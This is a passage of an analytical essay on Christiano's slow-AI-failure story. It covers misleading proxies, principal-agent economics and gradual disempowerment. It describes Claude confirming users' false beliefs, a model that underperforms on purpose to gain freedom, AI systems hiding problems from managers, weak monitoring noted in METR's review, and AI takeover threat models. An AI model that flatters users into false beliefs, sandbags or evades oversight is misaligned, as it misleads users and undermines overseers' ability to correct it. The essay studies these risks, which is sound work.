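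Only about 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. But the researchers point out that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

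False beliefs came mainly from Claude agreeing with users, and Claude seldom invented anything. In one group of conversations, users described coincidences or technical glitches as evidence that people were spying on them, and asked questions like "am I crazy?" Claude told them they were right, and they took each confirmation as proof. These users were trying to check their beliefs, but they relied on the system that was misleading them to do it.

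The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs up more often than average. The ratings differed more when there were signs that a user had actually come to harm.

| What had happened to the user | How users rated the conversation |
|---|---|
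| They had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| They had made a moral judgement at odds with their own values | Well below average |
| They had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote | Well below average |

This contrast comes partly from the method, because the researchers identified the second and third kinds of harm largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The speed of feedback may also matter. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message written by a chatbot may get an angry reply the same evening, and some of these users wrote that they regretted it instantly. Someone who comes to believe in a secret surveillance operation may never come across a fact that plainly contradicts it.

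Some of the users with false beliefs lost money or damaged their relationships, yet most of them expressed no regret. They presumably noticed the losses, but they failed to identify the cause, which is the third of the four stages at which noticing can fail.

These results have limits. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user later regretted it. The classifiers make mistakes, although their severity ratings were within one grade of human raters' more than 95% of the time. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

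The ratings matter because developers can train on them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw a model into the three harms, and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies barely changed how common harmful ones were. So the reward model was safer than users' raw approval would suggest, but it did little to reduce the harms.

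### Judging research that nobody can score

In the cases so far, somebody could eventually establish the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well judges can tell good proposals for AI safety research from poor ones, a task where nobody can establish the right answer in advance. This tests understanding of means, because a judge has to work out whether an approach would succeed before anyone tries it. It also bears on step 6, because people who want AI to help them repair other AI systems will need to recognise which of its suggestions are good.

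Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The experimenters checked how often the two pairs' preferences matched.

- Before the discussion, they matched an estimated 53% of the time.
- After the discussion, they matched 68% of the time when the experimenters counted only the judgements in which researchers had strong confidence.
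- For the final test, the experimenters kept 92 comparisons where the scores also differed by at least two points. Agreement there was an estimated 77%.

The first figure is sobering because specialists were judging work in their own field. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. The improvement is more encouraging. The experimenters measured agreement with the other pair, so people can't have produced it just by giving way to their discussion partners. But the experimenters set aside the less confident judgements, so discussion explains only part of the improvement.

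The AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of the comparisons. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

This looks like the gap Christiano expected, with models excelling at tasks that have a clear score and struggling with one that doesn't. But the test can't fully establish that, because its answer key is the researchers' opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. Choosing the more promising of two proposals is also a different skill from spotting one that an AI system has written to deceive, so we can't infer much from the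 77% about how well experts would spot deception.

### What institutions' records show

Clarke cites CompStat, New York's police statistics system, as a case where people tampered with a measure and got caught, but only after a long time. The city introduced the system in 1994, and the *New York Times* didn't sue until 2010 for the figures on minor crimes that helped reveal the manipulation. Many officers presumably knew much sooner, since they wrote the reports.

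The comparisons with minor crimes are good evidence that the police manipulated the headline figures. But they can't confirm that crime really fell by about 40%, a figure Clarke took from a podcast. The minor-crime figures are imperfect too, and when officers downgrade a felony, the felony count falls and the minor-crime count rises.

Recent measures of AI's usefulness have similarly diverged from results, and people have noticed much faster. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. A manager who counted only the code would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

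Some of the extra code may still improve programs that companies use internally, or go into products that will come out later. Releases and downloads are also proxies, and a company that started paying for releases would soon get more of them. They were useful here because they are closer to what customers want, and because the tools' direct effect was on writing code.

The research group Epoch AI found a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The two models roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one number. Epoch then gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard on any of these tasks.

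Epoch's staff could see the difference because they do this work themselves and know what a good result looks like. Tasks from a single organisation may favour one model by chance, so the 17 points may not hold in other workplaces. Epoch also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. An organisation that used these models instead of human graders might have missed much of the shortfall.

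### Who had the second measure

| Case | What looked good | What revealed the problem | Who could see it | Understanding tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Evaluators' approval | Answers reached without a time limit, and fuller sets of tests | The experimenters | Outcomes; also the system, when evaluators read code |
| Chandna and colleagues | A published experiment | The training code and a pattern in the answers | Researchers who reran it | The system |
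| Sharma and colleagues | Users' ratings | The content of the conversations | A team with access to Anthropic's data | Outcomes |
| Baig and colleagues | Models' strength on other tests | Specialists' considered preferences | The specialists | Means |
| CompStat | Falling serious crime | Figures for minor crimes and the way police classified reports | Academics, partly thanks to a lawsuit | Outcomes; also how the records worked |
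| Programmers' output | The amount of coding | Releases and downloads | Outside researchers | Outcomes |
| Epoch's index | Nearly equal scores | Grading by hand | People who do the work | Outcomes |

In each case, someone found the gap by using evidence that the system hadn't been optimised to satisfy. This supports the objection that people would notice, and in particular Ngo's argument that people can evaluate much that they can't practically train on. The second measure could be imperfect and fairly simple, since counting downloads was enough to cast doubt on a large rise in coding.

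However, the people who relied on the first measure were often not the ones who noticed that it was misleading. Evaluators approved wrong answers, and users gave a thumbs up to conversations that had misled them. The detection objection therefore works better as a claim about institutions than about the public. Detection requires researchers who have time and money and are given access to the evidence. A newspaper had to go to court to get New York's figures. Only a company that keeps its users' conversations, or a team it gives access to, can study millions of them, and the team that did so needed AI to read them.

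The cases also cover only part of Christiano's story. They show measures failing to serve their purposes (step 4), sometimes through deliberate manipulation and sometimes because a test left something out. None of them shows AI systems defeating repeated attempts at repair (step 6) or people losing control for good (step 8). Grue_Slinky's claim that there was no evidence of the slow failure therefore no longer holds for the early steps, though it still holds for the later ones. Mowshowitz's fear is harder to assess because it concerned things that nobody can measure at all, and a method that depends on finding a second measure can't provide much evidence about those.

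### The gaps that nobody found

A list of misleading measures can include only those that somebody caught. The list would look the same if people had missed a hundred others, so it can't show that people usually notice when a measure misleads.

The list exaggerates how often people catch failing measures, but it may also exaggerate how often measures fail. Researchers look for misleading measures, and a finding that a measure works well attracts less attention. One such finding is that murder figures confirm the recent fall in American crime.

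Experiments can partly avoid this problem. Because Wen and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, they could count the ones evaluators missed. The miss rates after training were 48% for programs and 65% to 70% for questions. Nobody has a comparable figure for crime statistics or for the effects of AI on society, because there is no complete list of the faults.

People can sometimes use two independent checks to estimate how many problems both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose one auditor finds 20 faults in a city's records, a second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's 20, so she probably found about half of all the faults. Since she found 15, the total is probably about 30. Together they found 25, which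 leaves about five undiscovered.

This works only if the auditors search independently. If they use the same method, they will find mostly the same faults. If they had 14 faults in common instead of 10, the estimated total would drop to about 21. That is also the number they found between them, so the records would appear to have almost no hidden faults. But the records could still contain any number of faults that the shared method can't detect. In Christiano's story, repeated patching leaves behind the faults that all the existing checks miss, so auditors who relied on those checks would get a low estimate even if many faults remained.

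METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report is a practical example of this problem. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and it was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Such methods might have given the same low reading if the danger had been greater, so the reading is weak evidence of safety.

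METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. That reason will weaken as the models become more capable.

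## Whether people can control agents who know more than they do

If AI risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it matters whether more capable agents are harder to control. Economists have long studied a version of this problem, because most people depend on agents who know more than they do. Patients can't check a diagnosis, for example, and shareholders can't watch a manager all day. Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that in the short term the loss of control would look much like "principal-agent problems in human institutions".

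### Principals, agents and rents

In the principal-agent model, a principal (such as an employer, owner or voter) delegates work to an agent who has different interests and whose knowledge or effort the principal can't fully see. The principal sets the terms, such as pay tied to results, and the agent does whatever suits him best under them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three costs that the economists Jensen and Meckling identified in 1976. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends it on guarantees of good behaviour, and some value is still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those the principal would have made.

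An agency rent is what an agent earns beyond the minimum that would make the work worth doing. Suppose a salesman has an 80% chance of a sale if he works carefully and a 40% chance if he doesn't, and he would want $10 for the extra effort. An owner who could watch him would pay $10 for careful work. An owner who sees only whether he made the sale has to offer a bonus of at least $25, so that working carefully raises his expected pay by $10. The salesman then earns $20 on average for effort he would have made for $10, so his rent is $10. If luck matters more, and a careless salesman has a 60% chance of a sale, the bonus has to be at least $50 and the rent rises to $30.

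If several equally good salesmen could pay for the job in advance, competition would drive up their bids until the owner had recovered the whole rent. The salesmen keep some of the rent if they have no money to offer or there are too few of them.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their leading example was the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

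Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between teaching tested skills and encouraging curiosity. If she spends *a* hours on skills and *b* hours on curiosity, her pupils gain 2√(*ab*), so they gain nothing unless she spends time on both.

| Hours on tested skills | Hours on curiosity | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A bonus for test scores alone gives the teacher a reason to move all ten hours to the tested skills. If she does, the time she spends on them doubles, and the value of her teaching falls from 10 to zero. With flat pay, she gains nothing by favouring the test, so she has no reason to refuse if the school asks her to divide her time evenly.

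Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general result using the example of a builder hired to renovate a house. If some essential part of the work can't be measured, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that workers enjoy working up to a point and don't care how they divide those hours, so they are willing to follow the employer's wishes.

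Flat pay has no simple equivalent in reinforcement learning, because a system that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from it. Flat pay works because the worker already has some goodwill, and an AI system would have to get that from something other than the reward, perhaps from imitating people. Training on a score can also have a more lasting effect than a bonus, because it can change what the system aims at. A teacher who chases a bonus may still care about curiosity and go back to encouraging it when the bonus ends.

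Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies are easier to apply to AI. They recommend putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs, so a school might let software drill spelling while teachers lead discussions. They also find that employers should restrict outside activities most where performance is hardest to measure. By the same reasoning, a company that can't judge an AI system's research should be especially careful about giving the system money or access to other computers.

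### Hanson's critique

In April 2019, the economist Robin Hanson compared Christiano's story with this literature in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* He found it plausible that losses from delegation grow roughly in proportion to what people delegate. If agents produce twice as much, people might lose twice as much to them and still be much better off. He read Christiano as predicting that losses would instead grow so fast that better agents would leave people disastrously worse off.

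Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support the claim that smarter agents are harder to control. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more, when luck affects results more, when agents are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate. They have not found that it gets harder when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents those agents earn are typically modest. Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a kingdom. He doubted that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off, and thought anyone who claimed that AI was radically different should have to make the case.

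Christiano replied beneath the post that these models also assume a perfectly rational principal. If the agent can work out things that the principal can't, he argued, the effect is much like that of the agent having secret information, which economists agree causes losses. In his version of the example, the child suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because the child then has to defer more and more to advisers to keep up in a contest too complicated for a child to understand.

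Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as what agents know about their own effort and ability, and that smarter agents needn't have much more of that information. He said that existing models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents didn't show huge rents either, and that Christiano should offer a concrete model if he believed a gap in intelligence was so costly.

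Another commenter pointed out a more basic problem. In the standard models, a rational principal can always refuse to hire anyone, so hiring an agent never leaves the principal worse off than not hiring one. Because the models exclude the outcome Hanson was asking about, its absence from them is little reassurance to people who might misjudge what they are agreeing to.

Hanson's request for concrete models was fair, and theorists have since produced some. Marklund and colleagues used one to show that fixed objectives become dangerous as agents get more capable, though the agent in their model faces no competitors. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who tests an AI agent, which can hide abilities but not fake them, before deciding what to let it do.

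- If more capable models have smaller biases, the designer can do as well as if she knew exactly what each model could do and wanted.
- If more capable models have larger biases, testing doesn't help. An able model would do badly on purpose to get the freedom she allows a weak one, so she can do no better than give every model the same permissions.

On this account, ability does harm when it comes with worse aims. Christiano and Ngo argued about whether the two go together. Højmark and colleagues' experiment on o3 is some evidence that they can, since training that improved the model also made it follow its grader more.

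In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, attacked the example of the child monarch. Richard III was supposed to protect the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and then probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, removed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists' models show modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish the worst abuses. A reader objected that he had picked only cases of betrayal. If advisers depose adult rulers as often as children, the gap in understanding may not matter. Nobody in the discussion had figures for this. Armstrong's narrower point holds without them, because Hanson does assume that institutions or rivals will restrain the agents.

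### What Carlier and Davidson found

Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the dispute more carefully in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, with help from several economists. They asked Christiano whether his story required unusually high rents, and he said ordinary rents would be enough to turn AI systems into a rich new competitor for influence. He compared this to China's rise, which he thought made Americans better off in absolute terms unless it led to conflict.

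Even modest rents could have this effect. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and AI agents manage people's capital in return for a twentieth of what it earns. People spend half of the rest, and the agents reinvest everything they get. After 27 years the agents own slightly more than half of all capital, although people's own capital has grown more than elevenfold. If people also reinvested everything, the agents would need about 83 years to own half. In both cases the agents must be able to keep what they earn, which a system can't do if its owner switches it off after each task.

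Carlier and Davidson therefore concluded that the literature is consistent with Christiano's story but provides little evidence about it. Economists study how much agents can extract, but not what agents later do with their wealth. Still, they thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, since the essay's wording suggests that life gets worse. They also reported the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people have used more and more proxies since the industrial revolution, and optimised them harder, while things kept getting better. This is good evidence about the proxies and the amount of search that people have used so far.

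Carlier and Davidson found no general answer to whether losses grow with the agent's ability. Rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and hard to monitor, so they might grow if more capable systems take on work that people can't follow. But AI systems are easy to copy, and the resulting competition could reduce rents. They originally wrote that agents would always get some rent, but weakened this to "could" after Wei Dai asked which model showed it.

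They also examined which of the models' assumptions might fail for AI.

| Usual assumption | Why it might fail for AI |
|---|---|
| The principal reasons at least as well as the agent | AI systems may reason much better than people; the two found only two papers with a weaker principal |
| The principal knows every action the agent could take | A system may think of a harmful action that nobody foresaw |
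| Courts enforce contracts | Institutions may be too weak to punish very powerful systems |
| Agents work for pay | AI systems work because of their training, though computing power could play the part of a wage |

They considered the shortage of papers on weak principals the most serious problem. A reader complained that they hadn't explained how they searched, which matters because they were reporting a lack of papers. They also warned that a small change in a model's assumptions can reverse its conclusion. Hanson replied that people make this complaint about every kind of economic theory. That is true, but models of the case in dispute are still scarce.

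Carlier and Davidson were less worried about contracts. They argued that if people couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems, they would soon realise this and stop using them. This is the detection objection again, and a reader gave the usual answer that people might accept small losses for larger benefits.

### Doctors, lawyers and AI experts

Clients can control doctors and lawyers without knowing medicine or law. They do it mainly in four ways, three of which require somebody to recognise a bad outcome.

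| Means of control | Who has to recognise a bad outcome | What happens if every expert is an AI system judged by the same measures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible results | The client | It still works where results are quick and plain |
| Reputation | Earlier clients | It works only as well as those clients could judge |
| Liability | A court | It works against the company behind the system if someone can prove the harm and its cause |
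| Rival experts | Nobody, if the rivals' biases differ | It largely fails, because the rivals share a bias |

People can best control agents who know more than they do when the results are visible. A patient can tell that a broken arm has healed crooked, whether a person or an AI set the bone. Reputation could even become a better guide to plain outcomes, because millions of people may use the same AI system and a hospital can count how many of them die. For subtler outcomes, reputation is only a collection of ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found that some Claude users gave good ratings to conversations that had misled them.

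Liability requires a court that can recognise harm and a defendant with something to lose. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an AI assistant for which nothing matters once the user stops talking to it, though its bad advice may go on costing the user money. Such an assistant has no equivalent of the licence and savings that a doctor can lose. The company that sells it can lose money, so a court can still give the company a reason to look for harm. But courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish what caused an injury, so liability weakens if the only witnesses are AI systems with the same bias as the defendant's system.

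A second opinion is most useful when the client can't judge the outcome at all. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a doctor who consults several AI advisers, each of which cares about the patient but also favours one company's drugs. Each drug has a single maker, so the biases cancel out when the doctor averages the advisers' goals, leaving only the patient's interest. The paper proves that competing advisers can serve her about as well as one perfectly aligned adviser, under further conditions that depend on how she uses the advice.

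But if the patient needs no drug, every company would still rather sell something than nothing. The average of their goals therefore favours a prescription, and consulting more advisers of the same kind doesn't remove that bias. AI experts that all learned to satisfy the same raters would be in a similar position. They might disagree about which treatment is best, but each would gain by making the patient feel well looked after.

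People could keep the rivals different by training them on different evidence or rewarding some for exposing others' mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues show that carefully linked rewards can make biased agents compete to do what the designer wants. However, those rewards depend on the true state of the world, so somebody eventually has to find it out. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that anyone trying to suppress influence-seeking systems needs to understand something that the systems don't. If people use AI to suppress those systems, they face the same problem in training that AI.

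Markets might restrain AI systems even if nobody notices what they are doing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divide computing power between useful work and raising a proxy score, and that care about both the score and their firm's profit. If the agents neglect useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it. But the neglect also raises the risk of a loss that would reduce every firm's profits without affecting the scores, and this weakens the restraint. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the model's parameters, and their central estimates implied fairly little neglect for now, though these are only guesses. The restraint also helps people only if firms make their profits by serving them,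 and Christiano expects profit to become a bad proxy.

Medicine also depends on doctors' own motives. Most doctors want their patients to recover, so lawsuits and second opinions only have to deal with mistakes and a minority of bad doctors. If every doctor wanted only good ratings, patients would need much stronger controls, especially for illnesses whose outcome they couldn't judge.

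## How later accounts of slow AI failure treat human understanding

In Christiano's later descriptions of slow failure, people may not understand what is happening or even know whom to ask. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano said his default picture was that the world would "gradually drift off the rails", with people having less and less idea what was going on. He compared them to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions somehow have no effect, and who can't find out what is going on or whom to hold accountable.

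The rich person doesn't understand the system but can still see that the instructions had no effect. As in the essay, people might also be unsure whether things were going well, but Christiano pictured a quiet drift because he didn't expect people to push back very hard in the cases where they fail. If they did try to switch the systems off, he expected manipulation or violent conflict, with AI systems already running most of the militaries that mattered unless people had been very careful. So if people came to understand the situation late, they might fight instead of drifting, and still lose.

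Christiano had already told Ngo that people choose AI systems by their results because they don't understand what goes on inside them. In his 2023 talk, he described lost understanding as part of how the failure happens. He said that the less people understand a field, the more they have to train AI on results. He compared training on results to selecting an organism by how well it does, without looking at how it makes decisions. This training then produces more systems that people don't understand.

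Christiano still treated lost understanding as one of several contributors. When an audience member objected to his picture of a world that nobody understands, he agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI if there were fewer systems and more human work went into deploying each one. But he thought some risk would remain even if he dropped almost any single point in the talk. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could take over, and they don't because people have waited until they are confident that the systems wouldn't try.

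### How researchers classified the story

In August 2020, researchers sent a survey to 135 specialists in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been responsible. It described the slow failure as AI systems pursuing easy-to-measure goals instead of what people care about, "causing us to permanently lose some influence over the future". The description doesn't mention human understanding.

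The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for anything else. Specialists therefore took the slow failure about as seriously as the alternatives, but they disagreed widely. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and the typical respondent's confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The result is also weak evidence of how likely respondents found Christiano's own version, because the description of the slow failure excluded cases where the fast failure happened too. Someone who agreed with him that a takeover would follow the slow failure would have put most of that probability under the fast one.

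In November 2022, *Threat Model Literature Review*, by a team at the AI company DeepMind, sorted published accounts of AI catastrophe by technical cause and path to disaster. The cause could be specification gaming, in which a system exploits faults in its feedback, or goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave badly in other situations. The path could be power-seeking by misaligned AI or the interaction of many systems. The review classes Part II of Christiano's essay under both causes and under power-seeking. It describes Part II as starting like Part I and then adding systems that develop their own goals. Without that addition, the story involves specification gaming, and the harm comes from many systems interacting.

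Neither axis covers human understanding, which makes sense because the team wanted to help researchers choose alignment projects, but it appears in some of the accounts they reviewed. In a later paper by Ngo, who had been sceptical of Part I, developers can detect bad goals and train them away as long as their oversight is good enough. Once models can reason about their own training, those goals escape detection, and longer tasks weaken oversight further. In this account, the bad goals come from training, and people's failure to understand the system removes a safeguard against them.

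One reader of the classification gave human misjudgement a bigger role. This reader argued that training on people's ratings already rewards any behaviour that deceives the raters, so there is no need to assume that a system plans ahead or seeks power. On this view, Christiano's slow failure is the more natural default, and it starts as soon as raters misjudge outcomes.

### Institutions that no longer need people

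Kulveit and colleagues propose a different cause in their 2025 paper. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions have less reason to look after people. The controls that people use deliberately, such as voting and consumer choice, also weaken.

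This kind of failure depends little on ignorance. Suppose a government raises 100 units of tax, 60 of them from wages. A policy that makes workers a tenth less productive costs it 6 units. After AI takes over most of the work, wages provide only 2 of the 100 units, and the same policy costs the government 0.2. Workers and ministers may both know exactly what the policy is doing to workers, but the government now loses much less by ignoring them.

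Kulveit and colleagues discuss lost understanding mostly when they describe how far the loss of influence could go. Markets could become too fast and complicated for people to make informed decisions or regulate them. Politicians could come to depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and "what the law even is". In both cases, failing to understand the system would make it harder for people to regain influence they are losing for other reasons. Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to remain understandable, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own. They expect this to become increasingly expensive.

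The paper also argues that people might not manage to notice and stop the process, because each institution puts pressure on the others. People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. As with most of Clarke's mechanisms, the main obstacle comes when people try to act.

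Proxies still matter in this account, because AI may more aggressively pursue things that institutions already reward but people don't want. However, the failure can happen without any measure being wrong. In Christiano's story, a firm turns to cheating when it finds that this earns more than serving its customers. In the later account, the firm could be completely honest and still serve people less and less, because 97% of its sales are now to other firms' machines.

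### Does it need misaligned AI?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system faithfully pursued its assigned goals. Whether this counts as a failure of intent alignment depends on whose intentions matter. In a reply to a critic, Kulveit called a system aligned if it "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He doesn't think the argument relies on misalignment in that sense, but he accepts that it does if alignment means carrying out what all of humanity would want after careful reflection.

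Another reader asked whether the AI systems in Christiano's stories were much less aligned than Kulveit's standard requires, and in the clearest cases they are. For example, a police system that hides burglaries from its managers isn't doing what they want, and it has their approval only because they misjudge the outcome. Christiano's stories therefore depend on human ignorance in a way that Kulveit's account doesn't.

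Well-informed people could also make choices that lead to disaster. One commenter imagined an AI system that honestly offers to build its user a successor with a 90% chance of being aligned. The user understands the odds but might accept in order to keep up with competitors. If users make the same informed choice for ten generations, and the risks are independent, the chance that all ten successors are aligned is only about 35%.

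Kulveit complains in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) that people keep reducing the argument to something familiar, such as "Paul's story about influence-seeking patterns". That phrase describes Part II of Christiano's essay. Kulveit is right that his own account is different, since it doesn't require any AI system to seek influence. Part I is much closer to his account, because in both, competition makes it hard to stop and humans gradually lose influence.

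He also complains that listeners answer each part of his argument by pointing to a different safeguard. When he explains how people could lose economic power, they tell him the state will redistribute wealth. When he explains why the state might stop caring, they appeal to culture and democratic institutions, and when he raises culture, they go back to economics or government. He finds this especially common among specialists in one of these fields, who understand their own part well and assume the others will hold. He also suspects that researchers avoid the problem because of career and funding pressures, though he admits he doesn't know what is really going on. Even if he is right about their motives, the specialists' objections still need answers.

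Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome, even if developers solve alignment and nothing more dramatic happens first, because people will voluntarily give AI more and more power. He doubts that humanity would survive it for long.

### Owners, kings and truthful advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply from August 2025, makes the best case against the paper. The critic argues that people may lose their wages, but somebody will still own the companies and the computers. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them, and if they don't, all income goes to the human owners. The critic therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people, which is bad but doesn't disempower everyone. Those few would include the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies. With alignment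 solved, they could have truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them if their decisions were leading to catastrophe. The critic guessed that scenarios where all humans lose power despite solved alignment were about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This objection relies on the owners understanding outcomes. They don't have to follow how the economy works, as long as someone can tell them honestly where it is heading. A reader of the original paper similarly argued that politicians would still see the consequences of what the state's AI systems did, even if the process had become a black box, and could replace a system whose results were obviously bad.

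Kulveit replied that formal power may not remain real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them, though his distant predecessors had a great deal. Another commenter pointed out that this transfer of power was not subtle. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs had seen what could happen if they resisted, and gave up most of their remaining power peacefully.

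The example of Charles I supports Kulveit's claim that titles can outlast power, but not the idea that people lose power without noticing. It also suggests that noticing isn't enough, since Charles knew who was taking his power and still lost it.

The critic then tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but aren't trying to seize power. Anyone who wants to compete must use systems that return a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the resources to their own ends. People who want to see this can, but others ignore rigorous studies showing that their AI advisers are unreliable about the future, because the same advisers do well on questions that people can check. Developers lose interest in offering truthful AI on subjects that make them look bad.

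That version is close to Part I, as the critic recognised. The advisers do well where someone can score them and badly elsewhere. But the main problem is that people are unwilling to accept the evidence that exists. The critic still thought such a large cultural change unlikely, because cultures often change radically as older generations die, and those generations may no longer die. AI that has to be truthful about checkable matters may also learn to be truthful in general.

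### When people's standards change

None of the three kinds of understanding protects people against a change in what they want. Kulveit argues that consumers can't simply keep culture on course through what they buy, because culture largely forms their preferences. People could then judge outcomes accurately and approve of a world their grandparents would have hated.

Christiano raised the same worry with Filan, as a problem separate from alignment. He said AI could change how people talk to each other and work out what they value. If that process goes wrong, people are "by construction now happy" with where they are, and nobody outside society can tell them to try again. He wasn't sure which to trust if a world with AI and a world without it ended up with different values.

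AI might not win such a contest of ideas. The commenter who described the kings' fate also noted that the French court read Voltaire partly because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. With AI, the commenter suggested, even groups with 1% of the resources might produce material about as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose the side they found more appealing. The commenter also thought Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right about much of what he said, which suggests that people might give up power willingly only when they had good reasons to.

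### Autonomy as a goal that is hard to measure

In 2021, Ngo couldn't see who would push society towards measurable goals. In March 2026, he described a pressure that could do so in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. He argued that the short-term benefits of efficiency tend to be "legible and quantifiable", while the long-term benefits of autonomy are hard to capture using economics. He uses "autonomy" to mean, roughly, the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you.

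Ngo's examples include free trade. American companies saved money by moving manufacturing abroad, and he says that even most US military supply chains now depend on production in China. The savings show up in prices straight away, but the loss of autonomy shows up only in an emergency or a war, which makes autonomy a hard-to-measure goal in Christiano's sense. Protecting it requires someone to explain in advance why a factory that loses money may be worth keeping, and that takes understanding of means.

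Readers replied that economists have studied trust, national identity and credible commitments for decades, and that a government can pay directly for the factories it wants to keep. Autonomy may therefore be less overlooked than Ngo suggests. By his own account, people have also warned about these supply chains for years, so some people did understand the problem. The same could happen when a country hands its work to AI. Quarterly growth figures would show the gain, but no comparable figure would show how well the country could manage if it had to take the work back.

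### Would people stay passive?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual failure leave out social conflict. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and an account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In Kasirzadeh's account, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms accumulate until society collapses, and damage to people's knowledge is one harm among many. Jedlička objects that in both accounts the feedback always makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that societies wouldn't reflect on what was happening to them.

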